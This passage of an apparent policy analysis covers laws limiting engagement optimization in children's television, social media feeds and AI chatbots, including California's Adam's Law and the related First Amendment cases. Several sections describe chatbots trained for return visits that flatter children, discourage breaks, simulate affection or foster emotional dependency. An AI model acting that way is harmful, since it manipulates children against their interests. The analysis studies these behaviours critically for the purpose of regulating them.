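The FCC's rules on selling are narrower. The ban on host selling stops a programme's characters or presenters from appearing in commercials during their own programme or immediately before or after it. For example, Fred Flintstone may not advertise cereal during *The Flintstones*, but he may do so during an unrelated cartoon. A young child who struggles to tell a commercial from a programme will find it harder if the same character appears in both.

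A related rule covers programme-length commercials. Campaigners had complained that cartoons like *G.I. Joe* were half-hour advertisements for toys, and the Act gave the FCC 180 days to finish a long-running inquiry into the problem. The FCC defined a programme-length commercial as a programme associated with a product, in which commercials for that product appear. This definition doesn't depend on whether a company made the programme to sell toys. Stations may therefore air *G.I. Joe* and advertise G.I. Joe toys, but they may not run those advertisements during the programme.

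If a station airs even one commercial for a toy during the cartoon associated with it, the FCC counts the whole programme as advertising. A half-hour weekend programme then counts as 30 minutes of advertising, when the law allows only 5¼.

An investigator can establish a breach of the advertising rules from a recording, without asking why anyone made the programme or whether children learned from it. In 2004 Viacom agreed to pay $1 million over excess advertising and programme-length commercials on its children's channel Nickelodeon. In 2022 the FCC proposed fines of about $3.4 million against Sinclair and other station owners for showing advertisements for Hot Wheels toy cars during the programme *Team Hot Wheels*.

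The rule is clear, but it does not address the larger complaint. Charren and others criticized the FCC's treatment of programme-length commercials in 1991, and a toy company can still pay for a cartoon whose main purpose is to make children want its toys, as long as it keeps its commercials out of the cartoon's breaks.

### The 2019 changes

By 2019, children did most of their viewing outside broadcast television. The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019) cites figures from the audience research company Nielsen. Between 2000 and 2017, the time that children aged 2 to 16 spent watching broadcast television fell from 115 to 37 minutes a day, while their viewing of online video rose from 2 to 123 minutes.

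The National Association of Broadcasters also told the FCC that adults over 18 made up 95 percent of the audience for educational programmes on NBC and CBS stations, and that about two thirds of the audience was over 55. It reported that, on average, fewer than 90 children per station watched any given programme through an antenna. The association had a reason to present such figures because it wanted looser rules, but they suggest that a station could meet every element of the definition with a programme that hardly any child saw.

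The FCC voted three to two to relax the rules but keep the total number of hours. Stations must now broadcast 156 hours of core programming a year, an average of three hours a week. At least 26 hours each quarter must be regular weekly programmes, and up to 52 hours a year may be specials or, under one option, short segments. Core programming may start at 6 a.m. The FCC also stopped requiring stations to show more educational programmes on their extra digital channels. It kept a broadcast requirement partly because poorer families were less likely to have fast internet or paid television.

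These rules still applied in 2026. Before a January 30 filing deadline, CommLawCenter reminded stations of their educational programming and advertising duties. In December, *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations* (Butts, 2026) reported that the FCC would drop an investigation into the broadcaster Entravision in exchange for compliance commitments.

### A purpose test for a chatbot

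A lawmaker could copy the 1996 wording and require every AI tutor to have education as a significant purpose. The homework tutor from the first section would pass this test even when trained on the reward that favoured the reply with a teaser, because helpfulness still had the larger weight in that reward. For the same reason, the tutor might still pass if the law said "primary" instead of "significant".

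A rule that bars companies from including return visits in the reward is closer to the ban on host selling. It prohibits one practice without regulating the company's overall purpose. It would also have a similar gap, because a company could reward the model for users' heart reactions instead.

Self-certification could work better for AI than it did for television, at least if regulators can see a company's training and testing records. The FCC had only the finished programme and the station's description of it, which was sometimes written to fit a rerun. But anyone in Cleveland could watch *Cómplices al Rescate* and object. A chatbot's conversations are private and differ from child to child, so the public would be less able to help regulators.

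A required minimum, such as a share of tutoring time spent on schoolwork, would probably become the amount most companies provide, as three hours a week did for educational television. It could still help if companies would otherwise provide much less. Companies would have an incentive to count too much as schoolwork, so someone outside the company would need to decide what qualifies.

The FCC could also refuse to renew a station's licence, a power no AI regulator has, though it almost never did so over programming. It defended the 1996 rules against free-speech objections largely by arguing that stations use public airwaves. Cable channels, which do not depend on those licences, had to obey the advertising limits but were never subject to the educational duty. AI companies do not broadcast on public airwaves either, so an American law on what they may optimize would need a different constitutional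 defence.

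## Laws on recommendation feeds for minors, and the free-speech cases

Since 2024, some American states have restricted how social media companies choose posts for minors. The companies have challenged these laws as limits on free speech, and one judge has considered whether telling software to maximize engagement is a form of expression. The European Union has come closer to regulating the optimization objective itself, though mostly through guidelines.

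### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system chooses and orders the items in a user's feed. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) summarizes the evidence that Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, gave a federal court in California about their systems. Each platform first filters out posts that break its rules. Its software then predicts how the user will respond to each remaining post. Meta's predictions include the probabilities that the user will like the post, comment on it or finish its video. A formula combines the predictions into a single score, which determines the post's rank.

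For example, suppose the formula is

score = p(like) + 5 × p(comment) + p(completion),

and the system has to rank two videos for a 14-year-old who plays the guitar. The weights and probabilities here are invented.

| Video and basis for the prediction | Like | Comment | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson, her own history | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prank video, her own history | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
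| Guitar lesson, average user | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Prank video, average user | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The guitar lesson comes first if the system can use her history, and the prank comes first if it can't. The objective is the same either way, because the formula rewards likes, comments and completed videos. A rule on objectives would change the formula, perhaps by replacing it with the probability that she would later say the video was worth her time. YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court that its system is already "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".

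### New York and California restrict the data

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, became law in 2024. It prohibits platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definition covers any feed that shows several pieces of media made or shared by users, and selects or orders them using information associated with the user or the user's device. A feed doesn't have to be habit-forming to qualify, so the law mainly regulates what information a feed uses to choose content.

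The law's exceptions let a platform respond to what a child deliberately asks for. The platform may answer a search, show posts from a creator she follows, and offer the next video in that creator's series if it does not start automatically. If she subscribes to a guitar teacher's channel, YouTube can show her his new lessons, but it cannot use the fact that she watched his videos to the end to recommend another teacher.

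SB 976 also requires platforms to let parents limit a child's time on an addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day. Until the end of 2026, the restrictions apply only to users the company knows are minors. From January 2027, they apply to all users the company has not reasonably determined to be adults.

New York passed a similar law in 2024, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which also restricts night-time notifications. The state's attorney general released the final rules on July 28, 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, they cover a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. The law firm ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) notes that the definition of an addictive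 feed generally excludes chronological feeds and posts from accounts a user follows.

New York also requires platforms to check ages and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification. An independent measure of accuracy will matter, because a platform that misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult can give her the addictive feed. The regulations require each method to be certified annually and platforms to keep the test results for ten years.

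Neither state regulates the ranking formula. A platform could show every teenager whichever videos get the most comments from other people, because general popularity is not information about the teenager. In the guitar example, the platform would show the prank instead of the lesson under these laws. But a system without a child's history also cannot detect that a boy keeps watching videos that make him hate his body and respond by showing him more. Limits on personal data would similarly hinder the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues simulated.

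These laws would cover few AI tutors or toys, because a chatbot's replies are probably not media "generated or shared by users". They might cover a companion app that recommends characters made by other users, but only its recommendations, not what the characters say.

### California's AB 1709 restricts features

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies to stop offering "addictive" tools to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). These tools include infinite scroll, which loads posts endlessly, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The law is a behaviour rule because it governs what the product does.

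An earlier, stricter version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), would have prohibited platforms with addictive feeds from letting anyone under 16 hold an account. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, supported limits on design but feared that courts would strike down a ban on access. In its own *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), EPIC warned that such a ruling could set back later efforts to protect children. After lawmakers amended the bill, EPIC (2026) praised them for regulating design while preserving access.

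The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the amendments changed little. It argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would still amount to a ban for under-16s. EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) also calls the bill a threat to the privacy and free speech of all Californians. In *A.B. 1709* (2026), a letter asking Newsom for a veto, EFF wrote that the bill would cut young people off from essential information.

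Whether EFF is right depends partly on how companies respond. Replacing infinite scroll with a "show more" button costs little. But if a company also had to remove recommended feeds and most notifications, it might exclude 15-year-olds rather than maintain a separate product for them. The law would then have the effect EFF predicts, even though it gives companies another choice.

An earlier version of the bill came close to regulating optimization objectives. A California State Assembly analysis defines an addictive feature as a psychologically exploitative one "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably leads to compulsive use". Under this definition, the company's purpose matters. If one app added autoplay to increase viewing time and another added it for people who have trouble using their hands, the two features could look identical, but only the first would meet the definition.

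### Europe's guidelines and the TikTok case

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms can meet their duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform complies.

They advise platforms to build minors' feeds mainly on explicit signals, which are preferences that users state through selected topics, survey answers, reports of unwanted posts and similar means. They also advise relying less on implicit signals, which software infers from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. A teenager who selects astronomy should therefore see posts about astronomy, even if she spends longer viewing celebrity arguments.

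This advice is about inputs, but it also affects the objective, because a recommender system often learns from the same signal that it tries to predict. If engineers leave viewing time out of the data, they can't easily train a model to increase it. They could still select for longer viewing through A/B tests, and some explicit signals also track engagement, as Meta found with hearts.

The guidelines also advise against exposing minors to persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, including infinite scroll and autoplay. This is closer to a rule about optimization objectives, because it concerns what the company built the feature to do.

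In February 2024 the European Commission opened a formal case against TikTok, partly over addictive design. Two years later it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system, and found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these could lead to compulsive use. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and suggested changes to the app's basic design, including its recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

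A later case against TikTok ended faster. TikTok Lite, a version of the app, gave users points toward vouchers for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case in April 2024, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the European Union. In August the Commission made that commitment binding. Rewarding people for watching is much easier to identify than a ranking formula with the same aim.

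### The US children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed to children or knows that a user is a child. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate consent to share a child's data with others for purposes that are not integral to the service, and the FTC said that training AI is not integral. A toy maker that passes children's recordings to an AI developer for training would need that extra consent. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely. The FTC had proposed restricting the use of children's data to prompt them to use a service more, for example through notifications. Of the proposed changes, this came closest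 to a limit on engagement, but the FTC left it out of the final rule.

### From video games to feeds

An American law on feeds or chatbots also has to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. If the law restricts speech regardless of content, courts apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. A law that regulates conduct with no expressive element doesn't have to pass either test.

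In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority held that games are speech, like books and films, even though they are interactive, so the ban had to meet strict scrutiny. The Court held that California's evidence was insufficient because its studies found correlations between violent games and small increases in aggression but did not show that the games caused harm.

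Companies rely on this history when they challenge new laws. In a suit against Nebraska, the internet trade association NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, compares the state's social media law to past attempts to protect children from books, films, rock music and video games (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The comparison has some force because much of the evidence that chatbots harm children is also correlational, and a law based on it would probably fail if it had to meet the standard in *Brown*.

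In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited social media platforms' power to remove posts or show them less prominently. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show in its feed. The majority compared this to a newspaper's choice of what to print.

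In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar question in a separate opinion about an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. This question became the main issue in the dispute over SB 976.

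### SB 976 in court

NetChoice challenged SB 976 soon after it passed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let most of the law stand for the time being. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". The court declined to decide where any particular feed fell between these two, because NetChoice had not provided enough evidence about how its members' systems worked.

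The judges upheld one smaller part of SB 976 and held that another was probably unconstitutional. The part they rejected barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. They reasoned that a like count is a message, that the law restricted it for its content, and that California could instead have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters. The part they upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, made minors' accounts private by default, so that only people connected to a minor could see her posts. This rule applied whatever the posts said.

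Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, describing their own systems. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its feeds are edited compilations shaped by its "expressive choices", which *Moody* protects. The companies also argued that people make expressive decisions throughout the process, including the decision to maximize engagement.

In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law, holding that the companies had not shown that setting an engagement objective was expressive. He reasoned that a company may decide to show each user whatever that user will find interesting, but the algorithm determines what that is. For example, a user who sees one cat video after another cannot tell from her feed whether the company's leaders like cats. By contrast, when a platform bans hate speech, people at the company have made a moral judgement about that speech.

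The companies cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market medicines to them. Davila replied that drug salespeople were already delivering a message, and the records helped them tailor it. He found no comparable message in a personalized feed. He also rejected the argument that the law denied minors access to speech, noting that they could still search for any video.

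The weakest part of the ruling is probably its treatment of *Moody*. The footnote refers to feeds that ignore independent content standards, but Meta, Google and TikTok all apply such standards before ranking posts. Davila answered that filtering and personalization are separable, and that some expressive filtering does not make everything about a feed expressive. A higher court could accept this or decide that the finished feed is a single compilation. The legal scholar Calvert criticizes the ruling in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), arguing that it harms both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

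Davila's ruling was preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result. Later that month he also refused to block the law during the appeal (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). The companies turned to the Ninth Circuit in September, and California filed its response in October, arguing that personalized feeds are addictive and harm children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).

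The ruling also complicates companies' defence against lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Davila's ruling calls into question whether a company in that position can expect the First Amendment to protect its recommendations as expression. If other courts agree with both rulings, a personalized feed could have neither protection.

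A law can also fail because it is vague. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a different California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, was probably too vague in its ban on dark patterns and its challenged limits on using children's data, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The earlier panel had rejected a vagueness challenge to SB 976's definition of an addictive feed, which depends on whether a company uses certain data. South Carolina has a broader law that requires online services to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as "compulsive usage". NetChoice (2026) is challenging that duty as vague and as a restriction on speech.

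### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Chatbots produce their own text instead of arranging people's posts as feeds do, and courts have said little about what this difference means for free speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output.

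In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review these rulings.

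The users' free-speech rights could matter more than the company's. A teenager who asks a chatbot about contraception or the history of slavery has an interest in the answer even if no person composed it. That interest would be a strong argument against a law that kept chatbots from discussing those subjects, but a weaker one against a limit on the optimization objective, which would still allow the chatbot to answer.

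### Speech or conduct

The argument that an objective is speech starts with a comparison to newspaper editors. An editor who prints whatever sells produces a different newspaper from one who prints what she thinks voters should know. A law that barred editors from choosing stories based on sales would clearly interfere with the press, and it is not obvious why using software to measure demand should change that. Video game designers also test their games to find out what keeps people playing, and games are protected speech under *Brown*.

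This argument is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, because training affects every sentence a chatbot produces. Lawmakers restrict engagement objectives because they dislike the results, such as flattery and guilt-inducing goodbyes. A company might argue that if a state could not ban those sentences directly, it should not be able to ban the training that makes them more likely. *Sorrell* also supports the company's position, since the Court struck down a limit on using data to make communication more effective.

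On the other side, an engagement objective has no content of its own. A company that trains a tutor to increase return visits may end up with one that teaches well, one that flatters children or one that frightens them about falling behind, and all three receive the same reward if they bring back the same number of children. EPIC (2026) describes the choice to add engagement-maximizing features to feeds as "content-agnostic". A newspaper editor who wants sales still reads the stories and decides to print them, whereas nobody at the company reads most of a chatbot's replies before a child does.

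A rule on the objective also would not ban any message. A company could still instruct its tutor to tell children about tomorrow's surprise. The rule would only stop the company from using return visits to learn which messages bring children back. Governments already apply labour and competition law to newspapers, even though both can affect what a newspaper prints.

The conduct argument seems stronger for a narrow rule against training or selecting a product to increase minutes of use or return visits. It is weaker for a rule that requires a particular aim, such as making every tutor pursue the state's idea of a good education, because the company would have to adopt the government's view of what its product should say. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is consistent with this distinction. A chatbot trained on its developer's written principles resembles a feed that carries out editorial directions,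 while one trained to increase return visits resembles a feed that responds to users' behaviour. A ban on engagement objectives would restrict only the second kind of training.

Even if courts found that such a ban restricted speech, they might treat it as content-neutral, as the Ninth Circuit treated the rule on private accounts. California would then have a realistic chance of defending it without proof that chatbots cause depression. A ban on training chatbots to express affection would be harder to defend, because it singles out a message, as the rule on like counts did.

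States can also get limits on design through settlements, without passing a law. In August 2026, as a trial over harm to teenagers began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by a coalition of state attorneys general. Lecher reports that Meta also agreed to limit likes on minors' accounts and to stop sending them notifications during school hours. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had held that California probably could not force platforms to hide like counts from minors. A company can agree to limits that a legislature could not impose, so a settlement with a chatbot maker could include a promise not to train on children's return visits.

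## California's chatbot bills, from engagement objectives to listed behaviours

In 2025 and 2026 the California legislature considered three companion chatbot bills that mentioned engagement. Lawmakers cut the engagement wording from two of them before they became law, and the governor vetoed the third. California ended up with Adam's Law, which regulates what chatbots do with children and for how long, but lets companies choose their training objectives.

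### SB 243 and unpredictable rewards

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 came first. An early version, summarized on the bill-tracking site Legiplex, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users on an unpredictable schedule, or from encouraging them to engage with it more, use it more or reply more often.

Slot machines work by giving rewards unpredictably. If a reading app gives a child a sticker after every third story, she can stop once she has it. If the stickers come at random, the next story might always earn one, so she has no obvious place to stop.

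An inspector could check for random rewards by using the app. The second half of the clause was much broader and might have covered a tutor that suggests one more practice problem. Neither half limited what a company could train a chatbot to maximize, because both concerned the chatbot's behaviour toward its users.

Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 without the clause. The provision that came closest to addressing engagement required chatbot operators to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Early versions also required outside audits. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that lawmakers removed the audits after companies described the cost and the risk of exposing confidential information.

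### The veto of AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored, was stricter. It would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations.

The version that reached the governor also covered chatbots that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and chatbots that optimized engagement in a way that overrode the bill's other safeguards. A company could still have trained a chatbot to keep children talking, as long as the safeguards held. But of the three bills, only this one reached the governor with optimization in its text.

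Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing that it could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He also wrote in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, that the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

The words "foreseeably capable" help explain his concern. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a cautious company might have concluded that no chatbot could meet the standard and excluded everyone under 18. A limit on the objective would not raise this problem in the same way, because a company can control what it rewards more reliably than it can rule out a bad sentence. Newsom promised to work with lawmakers on another bill the following year.

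### OpenAI's ballot measure

By January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI. On January 9 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required companies to use technology to establish users' ages, banned advertising targeted at children, and prevented manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

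Other advocates disliked both the measure and OpenAI's part in writing it. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, and the issue went back to the legislature.

According to the committee's staff, Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, still sought to build on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. OpenAI therefore helped shape the law's basic structure before lawmakers began to negotiate the details.

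### How SB 1119 changed

By June 25, 2026, SB 1119 required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. The bill defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. The drafters borrowed the impairment standard from California's definition of a dark pattern.

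Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to drop her only friend, and it replies that she deserves better. Under the June text, a prosecutor would have had to show that the reply validated what she wanted, that its main purpose or effect was to optimize engagement, and that it was likely to impair her choices. A reward model trained on return visits would have been good evidence of the purpose, as would an A/B test in which such replies lengthened conversations for the effect. Because the effect alone was enough for that part of the test, the prosecutor could have won without proving what anyone at the company intended.

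The legislature amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). CalMatters (2026) reproduces the final law and its earlier drafts, so readers can trace individual phrases from one version to the next.

| Subject | June 25 | August 17 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses, defined by engagement | No excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context | Same as August 17 |
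| How operators must prevent listed behaviours | "Measures" | "Reasonable measures", with model training as one example | "Reasonable measures", with no examples |
| Use of a child's personal information | Only for purposes the bill authorized | Only for purposes the bill authorized, expressly or by implication | Only as needed to provide the service, protect users or comply with the law |
| Default time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours per day | One hour per session, two hours per day | Same as August 17 |
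| First audit | After the attorney general issued regulations | By July 2027 for existing chatbots | By January 2029 for existing chatbots |
| What a harmed child could recover | Actual and punitive damages | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages only |

The August 17 version replaced the definition based on engagement with a list of behaviours. It also mentioned model training for the first time, as one of several measures operators could use to prevent those behaviours. Others included standing instructions and changes to a user's prompt during a conversation. Mentioning training would have directed attention to how a company had trained its chatbot, though it did not limit the objective. Lawmakers removed the mention of training eleven days later.

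The August 28 amendments also dropped a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and a ban on chatbots expressing emotional attachment to a child. They limited the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor about the bill that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that Altman's approach led to any of the changes.

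Some amendments made the bill stricter. The June text turned notifications off by default only at night and during school hours, while the final law does so at all times. Lawmakers also added a ban on chatbots claiming to be "capable of emotion". The numbers in the time limits stayed the same, although TechNet objected that the limits made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

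### Why the engagement wording went

The best evidence comes from the lobbying letters that the Assembly committee summarized for its July 1 hearing. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that "sycophantic" was a pejorative word with a subjective definition, and asked lawmakers to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban was too vague to obey and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff suggested clarifying the definition. The next version of the bill prohibited specific conduct, as the coalition had asked.

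Some advocates also wanted a list, but to stop chatbots from acting like friends rather than to give companies clear rules. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute and a parents' group favoured a New York bill that built on AB 1064, and the staff suggested following it. The advocates got less of what they wanted once lawmakers removed emotional attachment from the list.

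The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, asked for rules that would address the optimization objective more directly. It wanted bans on unpredictable rewards intended to increase a child's engagement and on training with children's conversations. The final law includes neither ban. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories had urged AI companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". Adam's Law does not require that separation either.

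Much of the bargaining took place in private. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part. A source close to the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were most contentious. The outcome matches the coalition's letter, but lawmakers may have made the change for other reasons.

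One possible reason is that the June definition of excessive sycophancy was worded much like the ban on dark patterns that the Ninth Circuit had found in March was probably too vague. Lawmakers who had followed that case had grounds to worry about the definition even if no company had complained.

OpenAI also argued more broadly against treating chatbots like social media. It told lawmakers that ChatGPT has no endless scroll and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the bill's departure from "legislation focused on the risk of addictive social media feeds". The company reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

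That figure doesn't rule out other uses, since a girl who asks for help with algebra can also ask about a breakup and still count among the nine. Companies also have an incentive to seek return visits even without a scroll, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### What a list catches and what it misses

The final law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour toward children. Some concern obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual abuse material or trying to diagnose an illness without federal approval. Others are behaviours that training for engagement could make more common:

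- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- praising or flattering out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to hide how much she uses it

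For the behaviours it names, the list is easier to enforce than the June definition. Suppose a homework chatbot tells a child that her answer to an ordinary sum is a work of genius. A prosecutor now has to show that the praise was disproportionate and that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Under the June text, the prosecutor would also have had to link the praise to engagement and show that it was likely to impair the child's choices. "Disproportionate to the context" still requires judgement, since a teacher might reasonably give a struggling child lavish praise for getting her first sum right.

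The list also covers some tactics that the June definition missed. The message "Are you leaving already? You should come back tonight" does not validate anything the child wants, so it would not have been sycophantic under that definition. Under the list, it probably counts as suggesting that the child needs to return frequently.

But a company that trains for return visits may arrive at tactics that nobody thought to list. A bedtime story app could learn to end every story on a cliffhanger. A chatbot could end every reply with an intriguing question, or save its most interesting facts for late in the conversation. The list does not clearly cover any of these tactics. The June definition would not have covered them either, because it applied only to validation, so removing the engagement wording made less difference than it might seem.

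Under the June text, the metrics a company used to train and select its chatbot could have helped prove a violation, but under the final law they are mainly relevant to whether the company took reasonable measures. A company could train a model to increase return visits, add a filter to remove lavish praise, and argue that the filter was enough.

The change to the privacy rule may matter more. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that the earlier text effectively banned all use of children's personal information, because it required uses to be authorized but didn't authorize any. Such a ban would probably have kept companies from training on children's chats, ratings and return visits. The final law allows companies to use the information to provide or maintain the service, which may permit such training.

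The list may also face free-speech challenges, since it singles out particular messages. In July the committee's staff wrote that the bill generally targeted statements that a human adult could be liable for making to a child. That fits encouraging self-harm, but adults are not sued for praising a child excessively.

### Who has to comply, and from when

The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records that Adam's Law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin on July 1.

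The law keeps SB 243's exemptions and its definition of a companion chatbot. It also exempts organizations that provide chatbots only to their own workers and colleges that provide them only for educational use, but schools for younger children get no educational-use exemption.

Eichen and Leong explain that apps will largely determine a user's age by receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. Chatbots that people open in a web browser may need another method. The state's proposed regulations would not accept a user's own statement of their age.

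A company that excludes minors must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but is exempt from nearly everything else in the bill. Forlini reports that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill. Under the text, that exemption is only partial, because the duty to determine age still applies.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a wider effort by technology companies to shape state chatbot laws so that some of their key products are exempt. The scope of these laws matters as much as their wording, because even a strict rule does not protect children who use an exempt chatbot.

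### Time limits and memory

Only a parent can change the default settings, which include limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. If the child's account is not linked to a parent's, the defaults stay fixed. Memory is also off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. OpenAI had lobbied to preserve memory, which it says helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and support longer projects.

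The limits apply equally to all kinds of use, so a child revising for a chemistry exam reaches the two-hour limit as quickly as one telling a companion chatbot about his day. The limits also apply to each operator separately, so a child who reaches the limit on one company's chatbot can switch to another's. The law does not define how long a child must stop before a new session begins.

Still, a time limit is easy to check and works against any tactic that keeps a child talking, including unlisted ones. It also weakens the incentive to lengthen sessions, because the company gains nothing from minutes beyond the limit. It does much less to discourage return visits, since a company can still train a chatbot to bring a child back for two hours every day.

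### Risk assessments

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must describe how it evaluated them and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only publicly available tests, it must explain why.

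The June version would also have required operators to consider "empirical data from actual use" and differences between age groups. The assessment could then have drawn on a company's records of how children respond to its chatbot. The final law requires a summary of evaluations and a high-level account of the methods, but not disclosure of what the company trained the chatbot to maximize or how it chose between versions.

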